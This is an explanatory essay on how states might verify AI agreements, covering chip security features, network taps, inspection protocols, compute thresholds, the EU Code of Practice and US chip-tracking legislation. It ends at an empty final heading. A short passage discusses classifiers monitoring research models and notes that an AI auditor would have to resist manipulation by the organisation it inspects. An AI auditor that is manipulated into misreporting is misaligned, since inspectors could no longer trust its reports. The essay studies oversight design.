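A senator voting on any of these proposals would want to know how the United States could tell whether China was complying. The methods for doing this are called verification, and they give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. At the World Economic Forum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI companies can't slow down because enforcement is difficult. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, quotes him as saying that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace.

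Governments have begun to make promises about AI that nobody can check. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Military AI is also especially hard to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider rules on AI-enabled weapons barely verifiable today and expect only modest improvement after five years of serious effort.

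Whether states can check compliance with a limit on AI depends on what a device can measure inside a data centre and what else it would reveal. Model weights, training data and customers' conversations pass through the chips that inspectors want to monitor, and armed forces may be using the same kind of chips. Governments are unlikely to accept an inspection that reveals those secrets to their main rivals. Diplomats therefore need engineers to tell them which promises they can check and what secrets each check would expose.

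Better verification methods can also make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which followed advances in missile verification. Harack (2026) later argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements possible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

### Six layers of verification

The most detailed survey of the options comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three of its five authors work at RAND, and they interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security and hardware. They consider only large-scale AI, which they define as work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months. An inspector would have to establish four things:

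- The owner really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared data centres.

A government that wanted to cheat would probably choose whichever of these was hardest to check, so a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could establish all four points once fully developed.

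| Layer | What it would detect | Readiness | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Differences between the chip's own signed records and the owner's declaration | Basic versions are on sale but probably not secure enough | Design features that both sides can vet, then build them into leading chips |
| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Some types could be added to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware | Build the taps, the methods of analysis and small computer clusters that both sides can secure |
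| Analog sensors | Power use, heat or other signals that declared work can't explain | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved | Learn what each kind of work should look like, and develop tests for false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Nearly ready | Set up protected channels and rewards |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Nearly ready | Agree on who may ask what |
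| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and communications | Already in use | Turn secret findings into evidence that other countries accept |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. A chip with both could sign a record of the model, code and data it had used.

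But inspectors would then rely on hardware that the inspected country owns and may have helped design. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in this kind of security technology from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both countries can examine and that don't have to be fast. But they monitor a chip from outside, so their estimates of what it is doing have a margin of error. Keeping that margin small might require one device per chip, which would mean manufacturing millions of them.

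The three layers that rely on people are cheaper and quicker to set up. They draw on the many people who know about a big project. For example, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. How well these layers would work against a determined state is unknown, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

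The layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" are less so in the search for undeclared data centres. A network tap can't detect a data centre where nobody has installed it. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory onwards, but they would need records, satellite images, informants and intelligence to find many of the chips already sold. If the human methods failed to find undeclared data centres, the technical layers would lose much of their value too.

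Successful verification also does not show that a rule is good. An inspector might prove that a country trained nothing above a threshold that was itself too high to prevent the danger. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to others. They also doubt that states could enforce a fixed limit forever, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to build defences.

### Where the Oxford report differs

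Harack and colleagues published their report through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, the same month as the RAND paper. Both groups think states could eventually verify rules on data centres. Their opinions are not quite independent, since Miles Brundage is an author of both papers. Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, also contributed to the Oxford report.

The Oxford group deliberately makes the problem harder by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing, partly because checking it would intrude on many more people.

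The two groups also disagree about how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues count three human layers of verification. Harack and colleagues think an agreement cannot depend on staff alone, because staff are too unreliable and access to them is too great a security risk. They would use interviews and inspectors alongside technical methods.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about hardware. Some leading chips already have confidential computing, so states could soon apply it to a significant share of the world's AI hardware. Adding new security features to chips would take years, and nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. But engineers could make separate monitoring devices with older, simpler manufacturing methods. The researchers think designing, building and installing these devices might take only several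 months. This is a best case, since they also say that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

Their most distinctive proposal is a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Each country's chips would produce a sealed record of their work. The country would later send the actual data to the neutral site, where software would check it against the record and test whether the work obeyed the rules. Neither side could look at the data. The plan would need a location both governments trusted and a decision about what would happen to the site if one of them left the agreement.

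Harack and colleagues say that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They say "maybe" for a system to detect and respond to computing emergencies. States can already verify agreements to pool money or equipment for a shared project, because joint institutions naturally show their members what they are doing.

### An inspection from start to finish

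The fullest description of how an inspection might work is Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. It assumes two hostile states that don't trust any chip the other has made. Imagine that one of them declares a data centre that runs approved models for customers. Combined with some checks from Baker and colleagues, the inspection would go like this:

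1. **Declaration.** The owner reports its chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors compare the number with sales records and check the building for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.
2. **Installation.** Technicians put taps on the optical cables that connect each group of servers to the outside. The part that copies the signal is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.
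3. **Capture.** A customer asks a question and the model answers. The tap turns this traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. Only the hash goes to the foreign inspectors. The owner keeps the data, along with a log of what it was.
4. **Challenge.** Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a guarded set of computers inside the data centre, with no open connection to the outside.
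5. **Repetition.** At least three systems check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared calculation. The owner trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. **Screening.** Software checks whether the work was training or inference, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the customer was using it for something forbidden.
7. **Result.** The systems release a verdict only if they agree. If they find no problem, the inspectors learn little more than which hashes passed.

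Random sampling keeps this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand. A huge data centre needs no more checks than a modest one. This calculation assumes that the sample is random and that checking a false record always reveals it, which engineers would still have to prove. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

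Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because AI chips round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The owner would have to record the type of chip, the software, the model's exact weights, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together. Cankaya has shown that software can use such details to reproduce the results of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model.

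A failed check doesn't necessarily prove cheating. An owner that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the inspection. But if the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. Test-ban negotiators in the 1950s had a similar problem telling explosions from earthquakes. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence, and wants the two states to agree in advance on how to investigate.

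Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, and then demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, inspectors could impose a partial penalty or demand that the owner temporarily shut down some chips.

This system suits inference better than training. A group of servers that answers questions can be fairly self-contained, with its most revealing traffic on a few outside links. Inspectors could use the system to detect undeclared training on those servers, because declared inference wouldn't account for the traffic. To check that a permitted training run followed the rules, they would need to put the whole cluster inside one monitored boundary or tap the much busier links between its chips. Treaties such as the MIRI draft require checks both for undeclared training and on permitted training runs.

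Cankaya and the Oxford group also disagree about where to examine the evidence. Cankaya would keep confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the owner's building. No secrets would have to move, but every site would need its own set of guarded inspection computers, and a leak from any of them could be disastrous. A shared centre would be easier to guard, but someone would have to carry the secrets there safely. Cankaya leaves open which option governments would find less alarming.

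### Could inspectors do the job without new technology?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that these verification mechanisms are useful but unnecessary. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and experiment records, question employees and visit data centres. They would have access to almost everything but no power to change it. Since companies already keep most of these records, governments could start quickly and develop more private methods later.

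Permanent inspection would expose companies' secrets to rivals. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets are poorly protected anyway, since employees change jobs, companies share ideas widely among their staff, and foreign spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is a reasonable point about research ideas, many of which do leak. It's a less convincing reason to give a rival permanent access, because an inspector could read all of a company's secrets, while a thief gets only some of them. It also does little to justify inspecting military projects, which governments would be most reluctant to open.

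The Oxford group says that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, whereas AI Frontiers says that states could verify a slowdown right away. They differ because they assume different amounts of secrecy. People could do much of the checking if the US and China were frightened enough to open their laboratories. Otherwise, the two countries would have to wait for engineers to develop ways to check compliance without exposing secrets.

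### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are much harder to check than its limits on training, because an algorithm can be a few pages of code or an idea in someone's head.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Scher presented at a workshop in 2026, lists 28 mechanisms that might help, without deciding which research to prohibit. They fall into four groups:

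- **Finding secret projects (8 mechanisms).** These include whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding informants. Its programme pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- **Monitoring declared organisations (12).** Automated systems could review code, inspectors could work full-time in companies, and researchers could register their plans in advance. The US has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.
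- **Checking what declared chips do (5).** Inspectors could look for new methods in training code, scan what models write for signs of forbidden research, or restrict chips to approved models.
- **Keeping capabilities from spreading (3).** Governments could stop developers from building AI systems that can do AI research, or at least protect the weights of those that exist, along with valuable algorithms and data.

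Scher notes that five of the 28, including the whole last group, discourage or prevent violations without checking for them, so they aren't verification in the usual sense. Some of the precedents are also weak. No state has used its right to a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list includes lie detectors, even though scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening people.

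#### What fewer than eight chips can do

Scher's most worrying evidence comes from Peter Barnett, another member of the MIRI team. In 2025 Barnett estimated how much computing power researchers had used to develop the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. About half had needed less than around 10²¹ FLOP of total computation, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days.

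That is half the size of the smallest cluster the MIRI draft would register, and a tenth of the training compute that would require permission. Even a complete register of clusters above the draft's limit would leave out enough hardware to develop about half of these innovations. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe for large-scale AI aren't designed to detect work this small.

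Barnett's estimate doesn't mean that anyone with eight chips can advance the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations help much more at a large scale. Researchers need bigger experiments to find out which ideas are worth using, and those are easier to detect. They also need a skill that is still rare. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a range Scher acknowledges is speculative.

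Inspectors are more likely to detect the use of a discovery than the discovery itself. Scher would have them check whether the code for training runs on monitored clusters contains unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop a government with a large secret data centre, but it would make small-scale research less useful to everyone else.

#### When AI systems do the research

All these calculations assume that people do most of the AI research. People were still important to it in mid-2026, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project, which currently needs both experts and chips, would need only chips if a model could replace the experts.

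Automating AI research would weaken the verification mechanisms that are easiest to introduce. Those mechanisms depend on people, and the few left on a project might all be loyal to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that do research to refuse forbidden work and report it, but whoever ran a secret project could remove that training or never include it.

Automation would also help inspectors. Few people would object to recording everything a research model writes, whereas constant surveillance of human researchers would intrude on their right to privacy. Companies already use classifiers to detect dangerous requests, and could use them to detect forbidden AI research too. An AI auditor could read a company's confidential files and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. But the auditor would have to resist manipulation by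 the organisation it was inspecting.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this kind of monitoring would have to cover nearly all the relevant hardware. The alternative is to keep the weights of the most capable research models from spreading, and governments may have to secure those weights before they agree on anything else. Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

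### How much of this exists?

By late 2026, a treaty could draw for verification on established practices from other fields, small technical demonstrations, and designs that nobody has built.

Most established ways of checking compliance rely on people. Governments already run whistleblower programmes, interview witnesses and spy on each other. Some monitoring hardware is also in commercial use, such as the 60 devices that Deutsche Börse uses to copy and record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. An exchange trusts the equipment it has bought, but a treaty would need devices that satisfied two governments, each of which suspected the other of tampering with them.

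The technical demonstrations are real but limited:

- Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests on private data. This showed that cooperative organisations can use the technology, but didn't test it against a hostile state.
- Two researchers built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model that used readings such as power and temperature to distinguish training from inference.
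- Amodo Design, an engineering company, has tried wiping a computer's memory in a way that an outsider can verify. Cankaya describes the work as early-stage.
- Cryptographers have used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to verify a single pass of text through a model with 13 billion weights. The proof took one chip 803 seconds. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take the chip about 28 days, and frontier models are far larger.

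These proofs could eventually make the guarded inspection computers unnecessary, but Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they become more efficient.

None of the complete systems has been built yet. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya writes that the first prototype of the full design is still to come and that it isn't clear how to install the taps securely or power them. The paper recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone. The Oxford group's neutral data centre still needs a roadmap. Tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work face major technical problems, and tracking chips from factory to scrapyard would require new rules, some of which American legislators have proposed in chip-location bills.

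Nuclear arms control gives a reason for caution. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides in a nuclear inspection could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is why the newer designs let each side use its own computers and compare the results. The approach looks promising, but hostile experts need to spend a long time trying to break it, and they have hardly begun.

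Very few people are working on the problem. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley, the first of its kind, where about 40 people largely agreed on what to build first. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, enough to buy about 130 H100s at 2025 prices. Funders announced another $2–10 million for related hardware the next year. Spending on this scale hardly amounts to the five years of serious effort that the Oxford group's forecast depended on.

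An agreement signed in December 2026 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, informants, intelligence and records of chip sales. These would have a fair chance of exposing a very large illegal training run, especially if both countries opened their laboratories. They would be much less reliable at detecting small research projects, and they would reveal more secrets than either government is likely to accept.

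Any equipment installed in Chinese data centres would also have to satisfy Chinese engineers. The Berkeley workshop concluded that mainland China had essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties, though there has since been some cooperation between researchers. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what the two countries could learn from their past cooperation. Its twelve authors include Chinese scholars.

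## How have technical ideas become law in Europe and the United States?

Some of the ideas behind the MIRI draft have reached domestic law, though no government has adopted anything like the draft itself. The EU and California regulate models by training compute. Independent experts wrote the safety rules that most leading AI companies have agreed to follow in Europe, and a bill to track exported AI chips is close to passing in the US Congress. The documents behind these rules show which of the researchers' suggestions officials left out.

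### Compute thresholds

The idea of regulating models by training compute comes from research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as training compute increases. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in compute reduces a language model's error in predicting text by about 11%. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic, which early versions of GPT-3 could barely do until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

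Training compute is only a rough guide to which models deserve a regulator's attention, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. In the summer of 2023, researchers who favoured regulation gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold, though they did not firmly recommend it. They warned that better algorithms would make models below the threshold more dangerous over time, and suggested one that would fall automatically as new models did better on standard tests.

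The number soon reached Congress in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, the testimony that Alstott (2023), a RAND scientist who had worked at the White House, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott said companies should have to protect a model from theft and submit it to independent assessment if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times larger than any system yet made. He also proposed that owners report any cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

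President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, less than six weeks later. Its reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order required the Commerce Department to set and regularly update technical conditions for reporting, and these thresholds applied only until the department set its own.

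#### Who chose the numbers?

RAND's part in the order is disputed. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited a *Politico* report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order, so he had a motive to exaggerate RAND's role, and RAND had a motive to play it down. Alstott publicly proposed 10²⁶ before the order used it, but the record doesn't show who in the White House chose the number or why.

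European negotiators, who reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, chose a number ten times lower. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission and the Spanish government, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, guided the part on general-purpose models. The only official explanation of the number comes second-hand from Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, which reports that the Commission wanted to capture the frontier models of the day, but that negotiators never discussed whether GPT-4 or Gemini would qualify.

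Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then the largest well-known model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The American threshold (10²⁶) was the next power of ten above that estimate, and the European one (10²⁵) was the power of ten just below it. This would explain both numbers, though neither government has published such a calculation.

Hacker (2023), a legal scholar's statement dated the day after the agreement, called the European threshold too high because only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. The complaint now is that the threshold is too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will exceed 10²⁶.

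#### After the executive order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10²⁶ operations, so the order's main threshold had probably never applied to a finished model.

California later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold. State senator Scott Wiener included it in SB 1047, a bill he introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a law aimed at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning.

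SB 53 addresses part of Newsom's objection. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definition. LawAI, a legal research institute, had supported this kind of review in its comments on the experts' draft report. The law also uses revenue as a second measure, applying its most demanding duties only to developers that make more than $500 million a year. But a small company with a dangerous model below the 10²⁶ threshold would still fall outside the law.

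The federal government has since turned to testing what models can do. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that a June 2026 order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and use them to decide which models the order covers. Developers take part voluntarily. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, suspects that officials classified the process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10²⁶ FLOP.

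### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Neither the United States nor the EU had justified its number, and the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for any fixed number to remain useful. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many weights.

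That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model's size isn't the same as its training compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

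Falcon has more than 22 times as many weights as the other model but took only about five times as much compute to train. A compute threshold set between the two would still have selected Falcon, the weaker model.

Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. Training compute leaves out the computation used at inference, which can greatly change what a model can do. The rules also left it unclear which operations developers should count, so a company could choose the method that kept it below the threshold. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to select a top percentile of each year's models, and would combine several measures in an index of risk.

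Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for and gives an inaccurate picture of the laws that use them. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter to identify models that a regulator should know about and that developers should test. The safeguards a developer needs should depend on the results of those tests. EU law already treats large online platforms this way. A service with 45 million monthly users must assess its risks, but the number of users doesn't determine what it must do about them.

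They also argue that the alternatives come too late, because nobody can count a model's users before it is released or test its abilities before it is trained. Compute is easy to measure, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold spares most small companies.

The AI Act is closer to this description than to Hooker's. It defines the models of most concern by their capabilities, and treats 10²⁵ FLOP only as grounds for presuming that a model has them. A developer can try to show that its model is safe enough to be exempt, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. One flaw in the wording is that it refers only to floating-point operations, whereas the American order also counted integer operations. Heim and Koessler recommend saying "operations" instead.

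Part of their reply looks weaker now, because reasoning models have gained a great deal from improvements made after the main training run. They had expected such improvements to be gradual and unlikely to let a model match others trained with many times more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and that developers can use one model's outputs to train a cheaper one.

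Hooker's percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would select only a few even if every new model became dangerous. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would rank in the top few percent of that year's releases. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) similarly argues that a qualitative test with several parts would leave companies too uncertain about whether the law covered them.

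Both sides want governments to update thresholds and add other measures, so they mostly disagree about whether a fixed number is useful in the meantime. It is probably useful as a filter, because if it selects a harmless model, the developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't extend to a prohibition like the one in the MIRI draft, because they generally oppose using compute alone to decide developers' final obligations.

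### How experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models that cross the threshold to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, but it doesn't explain how. It calls for a code of practice to fill in the details until Europe has technical standards. In 2024, Heim and Koessler noted that the Commission hadn't yet requested those standards, and that writing them would take months or years more.

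On 30 September 2024, the AI Office announced the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 participants met online for the first time. Three of the four working groups dealt with the most advanced models. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a vice-chair of one of these groups, was one of the few researchers who had already argued for compute thresholds.

The experts had to work fast. They published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March, and took comments after each one. The final text was due at the start of May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

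#### Three provisions, draft by draft

The best-known loss is the key performance indicators, which the second draft attached to many of its commitments as measurable signs that a company had done what it promised. The third draft dropped them, and the final version left them out too. The part on safety and security also went from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final version.

This made the text shorter and easier to adapt to new methods, but a company can dispute whether a risk assessment was "appropriate" much more easily than whether it met a numerical threshold. The final chapter keeps some firm deadlines. For example, a company must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights.

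Outside testing fared better across the drafts. The first draft already included a role for independent experts in assessing risks and safeguards. The third made an outside assessment the normal requirement before release, and the final text keeps this for model evaluations, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies an incentive not to find any.

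The first draft of the code listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft required companies to assess only four of them, because it moved discrimination to a list of optional risks and no longer treated automated research as a separate category. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was making protection of fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final text keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

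The code's most important concession may be that it lets companies define their own tiers of risk, based on what their models can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable. This attracted less attention. Companies have to justify those decisions to the AI Office, but the code sets no limit on acceptable risk. This follows Heim and Koessler's design, in which compute is the initial filter and capabilities determine the safeguards, except that companies set the capability thresholds themselves.

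#### Did industry write the rules?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, accused large technology companies of weakening the code. They complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had to submit questions in large online meetings and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

In the process's defence, every participant could comment on each draft in writing, and the developers had information about their models that nobody else could supply. The chairs were independent, and some had publicly warned about the dangers of AI. But companies had another advantage that better meetings couldn't have removed, because the code was voluntary and its drafters had to write something companies would sign.

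Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the code still required something of developers, though it doesn't show how much the experts would have asked for if they hadn't needed signatures.

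#### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the unit didn't grow, there would be more than four models above the threshold for each staff member by the end of 2028.

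The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

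These requests are an early stage of an investigation and don't mean a company has broken the law. A misleading answer can lead to a fine, and if the answers aren't good enough, the office can test a model itself. The office mostly can't enforce the rules on older models yet, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains.

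Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the EU, writes that the office now expects companies to sign the code or meet the terms of all three chapters in another way. If the office holds to that position, the experts' text will become the practical standard even for Meta.

### Tracking exported chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries. In a January 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed using security features on the chips to enforce such rules. Later that year, Asher Brass and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worked out how a chip could prove its location.

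Their method uses a chip's response time to calculate the farthest away it could be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away.

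A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also put it in another device near the server. The method is therefore good for clearing honest owners and helping inspectors decide which of the other chips to look for.

#### From proposal to bill

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House of Representatives, is a physicist who has designed computer chips. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It would also have required makers to report signs that their chips had gone to the wrong place.

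The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that lawmakers were responding to a congressional investigation that concluded the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The committee's version kept location verification and the duty to report, and required the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

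The bill no longer depends on the researchers' method. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains that companies could comply through signals from the chips, site inspections or sworn statements. Signals are the hardest of these to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Washington think tank, found in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest. A sworn statement provides little assurance if the buyer already intended to smuggle the chips.

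#### The chip makers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told lawmakers the company could comply. Foster is the only source for this claim. He says Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment.

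Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some specialised cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of those in use. Nvidia can no longer plausibly argue that chips can't report their location, though it hasn't shown that the tool would work against a determined smuggler.

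Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking features would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal-based verification protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. A chip that only answers a timing message reveals little, but engineers would still have to check the software that sends the answer. The bill also allows site inspections, which avoid this risk but cost more.

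Location verification could help inspectors count chips under a treaty, but Chinese officials may be less willing to accept it as a neutral tool if they first encounter it as a way to deny them hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking features when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips contained a "backdoor".

#### Status in December 2026

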